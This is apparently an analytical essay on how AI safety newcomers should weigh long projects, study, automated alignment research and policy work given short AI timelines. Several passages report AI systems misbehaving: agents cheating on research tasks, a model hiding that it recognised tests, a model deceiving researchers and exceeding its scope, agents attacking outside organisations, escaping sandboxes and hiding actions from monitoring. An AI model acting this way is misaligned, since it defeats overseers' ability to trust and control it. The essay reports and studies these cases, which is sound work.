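In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) defended projects that take a long time to pay off. He had been reluctant to write another book because AI might transform the world before it had any effect. He estimated that a book needs about five years to be planned, published and read widely enough to matter, but he gave only a one in five chance that transformative AI would arrive by then. The book's expected value was therefore still about 80% of what it would have been if transformative AI were certain not to arrive first.

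The same reasoning applies to a PhD, a new organisation, a major career change or foundational research. Ord guessed that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time once they account for AI timelines. A long project that is twice as good as the best short one is still 1.6 times as good after losing a fifth of its value.

Ord also gave examples of long projects that had worked. In 2009, he and Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to effective charities. More than 10,000 people have since joined. Ord once worried that he didn't have time to write *The Precipice*, his book about existential risk, but he has since met many people who work on those risks because they read it. These examples show how much a long project can achieve, but Ord picked successes, and many organisations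 and books have little effect even when they have plenty of time.

The loss of a fifth also depends on Ord's forecast. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that he gave about a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development within two and a half years, and a 50% chance that it would do so within five. On those odds, a five-year project loses half its expected value if automation would make it too late, so it would have to be twice as good as the best short project just to equal it.

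Greenblatt agreed with Ord that people should be uncertain about timelines, but thought most of them should still focus on short ones. His main reason was that this work has more leverage, because few people are working on the problem now and they can target their work more precisely if the world changes little before AI arrives. He also thought people reason better about dangers that feel close and concrete. And he expected work aimed at short timelines to remain fairly useful if AI takes longer, whereas work aimed at long ones seems less likely to help if AI comes soon.

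Ord accepts part of this. He thinks AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which makes direct work today more valuable, sometimes by more than the risk of being late makes a long project less valuable. But he also expects the world of 2035 to have different technology and politics, and perhaps different leading companies. Someone who plans closely around the companies of 2026 may find that those companies have lost their lead or that a government has taken over their work. Ord suspects that people already working on AI safety are putting too little into projects that take five years or more.

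Greenblatt's argument is strongest for research on today's systems, because some of what a researcher learns from them will probably apply to later ones. His claim that an extra researcher makes more difference in riskier worlds is weaker, because one more researcher changes little if nobody can solve alignment in the time left.

Greenblatt's preference for short timelines doesn't mean that everyone should do technical work immediately. He has also written that people should put more into building the longtermist community, including through retreats, because people who are trying hard to do the right thing are very useful. This is close to Ord's old argument for growth, though Greenblatt expects AGI much sooner than Ord did in 2014.

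### Should a newcomer study first?

The choice between growth and direct work is especially difficult for someone considering a degree. In the newsletter Multiplier, Trevor Levin worked through the example of a student who could either take a master's in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028 or go straight into an entry-level policy job. The degree would make her 40% more effective in each later year until the end of 2036, after which the rest of her experience would matter more. The example assumes that her effectiveness otherwise stays the same.

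If she treats the end of 2033 as a deadline, she has seven years of work before it without the degree. With the degree she has five, each worth 1.4 ordinary years, so the two choices yield the same amount of work.

But Levin thinks it is a mistake to plan around a single deadline. People will make some important decisions before transformative AI arrives and others, including how to use it, years afterwards. He therefore divided the total importance between periods, using rough figures that Greenblatt had endorsed in conversation: 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later.

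If the student's work counts in proportion to these figures, going straight into a job gives her 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 points by the end of 2036. Taking the degree gives her none in the first period and 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63 in the next two. Both choices give her the same number of points after 2036, so the degree is better by 3 points.

Levin then adjusted for leverage. He multiplied the importance of the first period by 3, because he thought work would be more neglected and easier to target if the critical decisions came soon. He left the middle periods unchanged and multiplied the last by a third. The products add up to a little over 103, so he rescaled them to total 100%.

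| Period | Importance | Multiplier | Product | Rescaled share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15 | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25 | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20 | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40 | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |

The result reverses because, before rescaling, going straight into a job earns 45 + 25 + 20 = 90 points by the end of 2036, while the degree still earns 63. Two years of study would make the student better at her job, but she would miss the period when Levin thinks her work could do the most good.

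Levin admitted that his multipliers might be completely wrong. He adapted them from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey, so it matters how far the early multiplier could fall before the degree became the better choice again.

| Multiplier before 2029 | Start work now | Take the degree | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 52.5 | 63 | Degree |
| 1 | 60 | 63 | Degree |
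| 1.2 | 63 | 63 | Tie |
| 2 | 75 | 63 | Work |
| 3 | 90 | 63 | Work |

The student gains 18 points from the degree, which is 40% of the 45 points available in the middle periods. She gives up 15 points times the early leverage multiplier. Levin's conclusion therefore holds for any early multiplier above 1.2, which is far below 3. The multiplier of a third for the years after 2036 doesn't affect the choice, because he assumes the degree has stopped helping by then. If its benefits lasted and early work had no extra leverage, the degree would clearly be the better choice.

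The result also depends on how much of the importance comes early. If the student accepts the shortest forecasts of late 2026 and moves 15 points from the years after 2036 to the years before 2029, starting work now beats the degree by 75 points to 63, even without a multiplier. People who care specifically about alignment may have reason to move some points earlier anyway, because Levin's figures include decisions about how to use AI after people have avoided the worst risks. Alignment research may come too late if developers have already lost control.

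Levin's example is about a policy career, where an untrained graduate can start work at once, and a 40% improvement is modest. Technical research may be different. With his multiplier of 3, two years of study are worthwhile only if they more than double the student's yearly output afterwards. That might be easy for someone who has never trained a model or run an experiment, but probably not for an experienced machine learning engineer, who could learn what she lacks while doing useful work. If the student also accepts the shift towards the years before 2029, the two years have to triple her output.

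Levin thinks a master's degree is a fairly flexible investment because the student can use it in many futures, whereas researchers who plan for long timelines have to guess what AI development will look like by then. Students therefore have reason to learn skills that apply to many kinds of AI system, even if these take longer to learn than the details of one. A student who could do nothing useful before 2029 without training gives up no early work by studying until then.

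## Does human research still count if AI systems will do most of it?

Even a researcher who starts early may contribute very little if AI systems eventually do nearly all alignment research. If 1,000 people work on alignment for five years, one year of her work is one part in 5,000 of the total. If AI systems then add a million researcher-years of equally good work, her year becomes about one part in a million, roughly 200 times less. If returns are logarithmic, as 80,000 Hours assumes, the value of her year falls by the same factor. On this view, she should leave alignment to AI systems and do something else.

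AI labour would make a year of a human researcher's work 200 times less valuable only if it arrives in time to affect the systems that matter, people can trust it, and it can replace what human researchers do. If each condition has a 90% chance of holding, assuming the ones before it hold, there is a 73% chance that all three do. In the other 27% of cases the researcher's year keeps its old value, so on average it is worth a little over a quarter of what it was. At 70% for each condition, it keeps about two-thirds. The prospect of vast amounts of AI labour might therefore justify discounting human research by a factor of 1.5 or 4, but not by 200 unless all three conditions are nearly certain.

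If AI systems can do most of a researcher's job but not all of it, her work may become more valuable. Suppose AI systems make 95% of the job a thousand times faster, but people still have to do the other 5% at their old speed. A project that took 100 days now takes just over five, so each year of human work yields almost 20 times as much research. Ord's calculator example relies on the same reasoning. Something similar has happened in Anthropic's programming, where human code review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

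### Can people check the work?

In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith asked whether AI systems could safely take over alignment research. He focused on a milestone he called an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), following the alignment researcher Jan Leike. An alignment MVP is AI that can safely do all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. It doesn't have to be superintelligent, and people may still supervise it. Carlsmith used to ask how hard it would be for people to align a superintelligent system by themselves. He now considers that the wrong question, because an alignment MVP should be no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence and could then do much of the remaining work far faster.

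He expects AI systems to become capable enough to do expert alignment research. A system able to take control from people could probably also do this research, and it would eventually need to solve the alignment problem for its own purposes. He worries most that people will have such systems but fail to get good research out of them safely.

An AI system might sabotage its research in pursuit of its own goals. But Carlsmith thinks there is a serious problem even if the system isn't trying to deceive anyone, because its developers still have to tell good research from bad. If they can't, they may train it to produce work that agrees with its reviewers' opinions or gets a good score by cheating. People who review a colleague's paper usually have evidence that she was trying to get it right. They have less evidence of this for an AI system, so they have to rely more on checking the work itself.

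Checking is easiest when success is measured by a number, such as how accurately a model predicts text. It is harder in ordinary experimental science, where people have to decide what a result means. But they can test an interpretation with another experiment, and Carlsmith thinks the sciences have a strong record of settling disputes this way. He worries most about what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, where people can only think and argue, and often never agree.

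Alignment research includes all of these. Researchers can count how often a model tells users what they want to hear, and run experiments to find out why. Deciding whether the combined evidence shows a new system is safe is partly a conceptual problem.

Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that reaching an alignment MVP mostly requires more of the experimental work researchers already do. AI systems that do this work well could also test methods for checking conceptual research. Companies have a commercial reason to work on this, since they will need to check AI output in medicine and engineering too, but their solutions may arrive too late to help with alignment.

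Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), at the UK's AI Security Institute, are less hopeful. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, they argue that even honest AI systems doing alignment research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe. Developers train AI systems partly on human approval, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones people don't notice. In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, but people who wrongly approve a dangerous AI system may not get a chance to correct the error.

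Combining results is also difficult. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten AI-written papers that all depend on the same assumption. Suppose there is initially a 50% chance that a system is scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals), and each paper reports a result that is twice as likely if the system isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance that it is scheming falls to 0.1%. If the shared assumption makes them all right or all wrong together, they count as only one paper, and the chance is still 33%. People who treated the papers as independent would then badly underestimate the danger, even if every paper reported its own result correctly.

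### Same model, opposite results

Two experiments published in August 2026 fit Carlsmith's view of what is easy and hard to check. Both teams gave research tasks to Claude Opus 4.8, which did very well when the task came with a score and badly when it didn't.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to reduce ten known faults in AI models, including deception, excessive agreement with users, and obeying harmful requests disguised to get past safety training. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and tried it on a small model for about 30 minutes. It then saw the method's score on three to five public tests, read the other agents' findings, and tried again. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's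 general abilities, and hid one test per fault from the agents.

The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults, on the secret tests as well as the public ones. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The team asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the faults, in up to eight hours each. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average search of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

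The comparison favoured the agents. The people never saw how their ideas scored and couldn't improve them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which probably scored well by luck. For this reason, Chen and colleagues say the comparison wasn't a direct contest. They also found cheating in 2.4% of the agents' 1,601 attempts, though none of the methods they reported came from it. Two of the three authors have ties to Anthropic, which makes the model.

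In a smaller trial, the researchers had a weaker model align a stronger one, which developers would need to do repeatedly if AI systems took over alignment research. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared about 2,400 training examples for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best result from 60 hours of trying different solutions scored 65% on an audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released model. This is impressive for so little data, but the unfinished version had already received some alignment training, and the trial measured only those ten faults.

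Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) has a bolder title than the paper whose results it announced. The paper's title mentions only "well-characterized" failures, which is more accurate because an agent can't work towards a better score on a failure that nobody knows how to measure.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents running Claude Opus 4.8 on research questions with no built-in score. These were the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. For each question, an agent had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. They rejected both, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

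The agents did all the programming without help, but they had poor research judgement. They tested ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. AI reviewers criticised their drafts dozens of times and never recommended acceptance, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

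Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

Both companies have since released stronger models, which might do better. But METR found that even in October, Anthropic's AI couldn't do the most important research on its own.

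### Will capabilities research speed up first?

If AI systems are best at work that can be scored, they may speed up capabilities research, which makes AI more powerful, before they speed up safety research. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, a 2026 post, forecasts which areas AI will make ten times faster first. It rates five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher ratings for areas that AI should speed up sooner. The weighted averages were 5.21 for safety and 6.45 for capabilities.

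| Factor | Weight | Safety average | Capabilities average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| More engineering than insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Plenty of existing data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Clear signs of success or failure | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Limited by labour, not computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Low risk of sabotage by AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Commercial incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |

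The two factors with the most weight almost cancel out. Success is much easier to recognise in capabilities research, but that research also needs more computing power, which extra AI labour can't directly supply. Most of the remaining gap comes from capabilities research needing less insight, facing less risk of sabotage and earning companies more money. The order would reverse only if the factor for computing power counted more than twice as much. Even with the author's weights, three of the safety areas scored higher than research on better algorithms for pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of training a language model.

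The author spent about a week on the forecast, was quite unsure of the weights and asked readers to take the conclusions lightly. The ratings combine the author's judgement with that of three chatbots. More powerful AI might speed up every area at nearly the same time, in which case the order would hardly matter.

The ratings don't show how long safety research would lag behind, but even a short lag could be dangerous. In one of the author's scenarios, capabilities research becomes ten times faster in 2030 and alignment research does so in 2032. In those two years, AI capabilities would advance as much as they would in 20 years at today's pace.

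*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) argues for the same order. A model can't fake being good at mathematics, but it can behave well just for a safety test, as o3 may have done. Lermen cites Anthropic's examination of Claude Mythos Preview, which found internal signs that the model recognised a test in 29% of cases, although it said so in only about 1%. He also thinks alignment has conceptual questions with no equivalent in capabilities research, such as what it means for a system to be aligned.

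Lermen estimates that 10,000 AI researchers would produce about 10,000 times as much text as 1,000 people could read if those people did nothing else. People would need other AI systems to summarise it, and they would have to trust the summaries. But building AI systems that people can trust is one of the goals of alignment research.

The forecast and Lermen's paper are not strong independent evidence. The forecast draws on Carlsmith's account of which research is easy to check, and Lermen's paper is a position paper with no new experiments. Chen and colleagues' results also show that some alignment problems have useful scores. Capabilities research probably has its largest advantage over alignment research on problems that nobody can yet measure, so finding ways to measure them could reduce that advantage.

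Companies can also affect the order by how they allocate computing power. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that in a sample week in July 2026, safety work received about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development. In the AI-driven part of that research, safety's share was about 12%. Anthropic pointed out that safety research can take a lot of time without needing as much computing power as training a leading model.

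### Leaving AI systems something to continue

*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a 2025 post, defends research that people have no hope of finishing themselves. People can direct AI researchers towards a problem only if they understand it well enough to describe it. They might need decades to turn a theory of how ideal agents make decisions into something practical, but a few years of work could be enough to tell AI researchers what to pursue. Without that work, people would have to rely more on the AI systems' own judgement about what to study.

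The experiment by Chen and colleagues gives this argument some support. With an initial review of the literature, the agents closed 29.4% of the gap between the model's original scores and perfect ones. Without it, they closed 20.7%, though that figure comes from a single run, so the difference could be partly luck. The agents' methods also stayed close to published work. For example, 98% of their methods for reducing excessive agreement with users built on an approach that human researchers had published in 2023.

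But giving an agent one researcher's specific idea as a starting point didn't improve its results. All the agents could read the same literature, so human ideas may still be useful to them. The result suggests that an agent gains more from a whole literature than from one person's advice, at least when it has a score to follow. That is only modest encouragement for a newcomer, whose papers would be a tiny part of the literature.

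One reader of the 2025 post estimated that short timelines still make such research about ten times less useful, because the same hours could go to existing systems or policy. The reader also warned that mistaken theories might lead AI researchers in the wrong direction, and that theorists have an obvious motive to believe their work still matters.

Another pointed out that someone has to choose to spend AI labour on the unfinished research, so work that company leaders don't respect might stay unfinished. Others replied that independent researchers could continue it with publicly available models. But they may not be able to if companies keep their best models and most of their computing power for themselves.

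Unfinished human research is most valuable to the AI systems that continue it when the hard part is working out what question to ask. It is much less valuable when people already know the question and an agent could repeat years of human work in an afternoon.

### Which human work gains value?

Anthropic, a major AI company, estimated that its AI system Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude counted as leading a task if it completed most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervised. It didn't work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

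Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that Anthropic based the estimate on internal records, including Slack messages, which outsiders can't easily check. There is some reason to be cautious about the company's measurements of itself. In May, METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automating AI research and concluded that the staff survey the report relied on provided little evidence about the overall risk.

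The change may be speeding up. In a November version of its filing to sell shares to the public, quoted by Zvi in *AI #193*, Anthropic warns that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

Work with a clear score loses the most value. A newcomer who plans to adjust training methods to raise a score on a public test would compete with agents that do this for $4 an hour. Programming and running routine experiments are losing value for similar reasons. One reader of the 2025 post recommended putting off projects that need a lot of engineering until AI makes engineering cheap.

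Building tests becomes more valuable because the agents need a reliable target. Chen and colleagues found that when agents worked on only one test, their improvements didn't carry over to others. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, says that designing tests is often the hardest part of experimental alignment research. He groups it with conceptual work and thinks AI systems could easily automate the rest of experimental research without automating test design.

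Judging results becomes more valuable too, since AI systems produce far more than people can review. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at once on its most-used internal platform. Its monitoring software flags roughly 100,000 records of their activity each week for review, but sends only about 50 to a person. Someone who can design a better way to choose those 50, or recognise a serious problem in one of them, affects a lot of AI work.

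The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues suggests that people are also still better at choosing problems and knowing when to abandon an approach. That advantage may be shrinking. According to gentic.news, Anthropic found that its best model picked a better next step than a human researcher 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But choosing the next step in a project is much easier than choosing a problem to spend a year on.

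All this favours people who already have good research judgement. Beginners have usually developed it by running the kinds of experiments that AI agents now run, so a newcomer may have to learn it mainly by checking the agents' work.

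## Will developers use the results, or would policy work do more?

Alignment research makes AI safer only if the companies building the most powerful systems use it. One of the Stanford students pointed out to Shlegeris that developers would have to hear about a solution, find it affordable and decide to adopt it. Shlegeris made this a separate crux and estimated a 70% chance that developers would use good solutions.

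### What alignment costs a developer

The "alignment tax" is the extra cost, delay or lost capability of building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. Shlegeris was fairly hopeful that developers would accept a small tax. He thought they would probably build an aligned system if it cost only 10% more and someone could understand in a day why it was aligned. People at DeepMind and OpenAI had told him they wanted their AI to be aligned because they didn't want to kill everyone, and he believed them.

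He was much more worried about a large tax. Suppose a subtly unaligned system costs $10 billion, an aligned one costs $100 billion, and both prices halve every year. A developer with $10 billion can afford the aligned system after about 3.3 years, when its price has fallen tenfold. By then the unaligned system costs $1 billion, and every rival with $10 billion has been able to build one since the start.

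With prices halving each year, any alignment tax can be converted into a delay in this way.

| Price of the aligned system | Extra wait on the same budget |
|---|---|
| 10% more | 7 weeks |
| 50% more | 7 months |
| Twice as much | 1 year |
| Ten times as much | 3.3 years |

A developer could shorten the wait by spending more. If its budget doubled every year, it could afford the system that costs ten times as much after about 1.7 years.

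Shlegeris thought the most likely case was that an aligned system would take about three years longer to build. Success would then depend on whether the developer building it had a three-year lead, which he doubted. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If prices halve each year, a three-month lead would offset an alignment tax of about 19%.

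Researchers can lower the alignment tax, so whether developers use their work depends partly on what the researchers choose to study. RLHF made chatbots at least modestly better, which gave companies a reason to adopt it whatever they thought about safety. A method for detecting deception in a system that customers already like has no such advantage. It may cost money and delay a release, and its main benefit is preventing a disaster that might not have happened.

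What developers had told Shlegeris didn't reassure the student, who said that almost any software company will praise good security and then not practise it. Shlegeris agreed, and added that this is how everyone might die. He was optimistic only about cases where alignment was cheap and easy to understand.

Staffing figures give the student some support. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* put safety teams at less than 5% of staff at each of five large AI companies, and at less than 1% at one of them. This suggests that safety was a minor part of what these companies were paying for, though it doesn't prove neglect, since a small team can produce a method that the whole company uses.

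### What developers did in 2026

Shlegeris had to rely on what developers said they would do. In 2026, the two leading companies had to decide how much delay they would accept for safety.

Anthropic's first decision, to drop a safety promise in February 2026, counts against the premise. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy listed the protections it would need as its models became more capable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes its explanation for dropping the promise, which was that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. An executive also said it made no sense to make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing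 ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

This is strong evidence about how developers would respond to a large alignment tax. Anthropic recruits partly on its reputation for responsible behaviour, and even it wouldn't promise to accept a disadvantage that its rivals could avoid. But a company that drops a promise to pause may still pause, as Anthropic later did.

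OpenAI paused training first. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company stopped some of its most advanced training and moved resources towards safety after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Anthropic, whose models had also breached outside organisations, said at the end of August that it had paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

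In September OpenAI paused again and cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had tried to deceive researchers during internal tests and had gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI described the problem more mildly, saying the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done (*OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, Bloomberg, 2026).

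| Step | What came before it | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some advanced training, August | Its agents attack Hugging Face | Two weeks |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models, September | A research model gains limited internet access | 11 days |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra, September | The model does badly in internal tests | Nearly two months until GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Anthropic delays training its next model, November | No incident, by Anthropic's account | At least six weeks |

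OpenAI cancelled the release because of what its tests showed, which is good evidence that developers will sometimes act on safety research before anyone outside is harmed. But cancelling a release may not slow research much, because a company can keep using the model internally. Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, similarly said in September that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

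Anthropic has postponed the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January 2027 to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the company has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. It will delay pre-training further if its safeguards aren't good enough by January, though smaller research projects are continuing in the meantime.

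Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay. But he had named the attack on Hugging Face in September as one of two reasons for slowing down, so the attack probably made the decision easier.

He called a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. If prices halve each year, six weeks equals an alignment tax of about 8%. So in the best example from 2026, a company accepted roughly the small tax that Shlegeris had been hopeful about. None of these steps shows that a company would accept the three-year delay he thought more likely. Both companies also kept releasing advanced models, including two from Anthropic in November, according to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026).

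### Acting after an incident

Developers who act mainly after something has gone wrong have little time for new research. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape their restricted environments, fixed the flaws this exposed, and cut off internet access. These changes made it harder for agents to escape without making them less inclined to try.

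Nobody is likely to invent and test a new alignment method in 11 days, but a company could start using one that researchers had already finished. This is a reason to do the work early, even if developers ignore it at first. Ignored work helps only if people can still respond after the first serious failure.

Developers can also miss problems that are easy to fix. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and the research group Redwood found a weakness that could have let OpenAI's agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI later told them it had patched the weaknesses affecting its live safeguards, though the reviewers hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The weakness had probably gone unfixed because nobody had looked closely enough, rather than because it was hard to fix.

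Amodei thinks competition can spread good practice without an incident, in what he calls a "race to the top". When someone takes a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that after a few candidates have done this, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

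OpenAI quickly matched one of Anthropic's commitments, to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. But Zvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has given evaluators all the access it promised. He also objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front to influence its rivals this way, which encourages them to build superintelligence faster. He thinks the influence isn't worth the faster race if the safety standard at the front is still far too low.

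### The case for buying time

If developers will accept only a few weeks of delay, someone who wants to make AI safer might do more good by working to get them more time. Michael Dickens, who writes about where to give money effectively, argues that people in AI safety do too much alignment research and too little work to lengthen timelines.

In *Where I am donating in 2024*, Dickens wrote that alignment research may well fail to solve the problem before superintelligent AI arrives. He was most optimistic about persuading governments to slow or pause development. He said he had no expertise in AI and couldn't tell which alignment research was most promising, but noted that experts don't agree either. In *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose* (2026), he put the risk of human extinction on the present course at 25% or more. He estimated that research on making AI more capable gets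 about 100 times as much investment as alignment, and contrasted this with the care taken in the Apollo programme.

MIRI had moved to policy partly because it, too, doubted that alignment research would succeed in time. In *We're not ready*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, gave more than a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive within a few years, and thought adequate protection couldn't be ready by then. He thought even decades might not be enough, because alignment needed scientific breakthroughs that nobody could schedule.

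Some people also favour policy because of problems with alignment research itself. *Safety concerned EAs should prioritize AI governance* argues that much of this research also makes AI more capable, and that people outside the leading companies can contribute less because they can't use the newest models. RLHF is a disputed example of the first problem. The second may be less serious for someone a leading company would hire. However, Reed reports that one researcher thinks alignment staff at these companies now face diminishing returns and should move to government or independent nonprofits.

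Delaying dangerous AI is attractive because it gives every alignment researcher more time. If 1,000 people work on alignment, a one-year delay adds 1,000 researcher-years, while a newcomer adds one for each year she works. A year of policy work would therefore match a year of research if it delayed dangerous AI by a thousandth of a year on average, or about nine hours. An advocate with a 1 in 250 chance of causing a three-month delay would reach that average.

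Delaying AI by nine hours may be hard for one person to do in a year of policy work. If 500 people averaged that much, together they would delay AI by about six months. The calculation also leaves out any chance that advocacy makes things worse. But a delay would allow more time for research that has to be done in sequence, which hiring more people can't do, and it could also help governments prepare.

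### Calls to pace the frontier

AI company employees are also asking for more time. In 2026, more than 1,300 of them, from every leading American AI company, signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to Fist and Khan in *Should we pace AI self improvement*. OpenAI and Anthropic both posted messages of support.

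The signatories asked for the tools to control the pace, which is less than asking for a slowdown now. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a country or worldwide build AI above a specified capability level. Pacing could mean a long halt or a small adjustment, so people who sign the same letter may want very different policies.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, calls for evaluators inside companies, coordination among democratic countries on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. In November Amodei added five principles for legislation. One would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, during which it can still use the model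 for safety research if it has judged the model safe enough for internal use.

Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". Some critics think this makes his proposals far too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Others doubt Anthropic's motives. When the company wrote in June that the world should have the option of a pause, Manton (2026) remarked in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* that Anthropic would keep earning billions of dollars while its competitors stood still. That is a reason to examine the details of a company's proposal, but a slowdown that benefits Anthropic could still make AI safer.

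### Can anyone slow AI down?

Governments may refuse. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China called it a "Cold War playbook". Trump has since signed a voluntary accord with AI companies, and the United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but neither step requires anyone to slow down. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which improves the chances of a law, but Trump could still veto it.

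In 2020, Shlegeris thought it was hard to get governments to do complicated things correctly, and said he would feel "pretty screwed" if survival depended on politicians understanding how to regulate AI chips. In the long run, though, he expected governments to restrict the computing power needed for dangerous AI, much as they restrict plutonium. A slowdown is difficult partly because it would need such a law sooner. Amodei also accepts that passing laws takes time, and wants companies to agree on voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

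Another danger is that a slowdown would let less careful developers take the lead. Anthropic gave this as its reason for dropping its promise, and it is a strong objection to one company pausing alone. If a company is three months ahead and pauses for a year, it delays the most advanced AI by at most three months before a rival takes the lead. The objection is weaker against a law that covers every American developer, since the competition then has to come from abroad. Amodei would also restrict China's access to advanced chips, and Zvi thinks America's lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

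People who work on AI could also try to slow it by leaving the field. In a discussion of *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, one commenter argued that this can't achieve much, because many developers see no danger and will carry on, and their work will get easier as computing gets cheaper. The commenter concluded that people should concentrate on solving alignment. Another replied that capabilities are so far ahead that alignment probably won't be solved in time, even with much more money and staff.

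Both commenters could be right that the other's plan is unlikely to work. If slowing AI and alignment research each have only a small chance of success, a newcomer has to compare the two, and the second commenter's argument does not show that policy work is more likely to succeed.

### Time and research

A delay could also be wasted. Amodei thought that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because researchers couldn't have used the time well. He compared studying alignment in the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

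That is an argument for combining delay with alignment research. In the earlier calculation, a year's delay added 1,000 researcher-years only because 1,000 people were working on alignment. With 100 researchers, it would add 100. A newcomer who would have had five years to work before dangerous AI arrived can also do twice as much if someone else delays it by another five.

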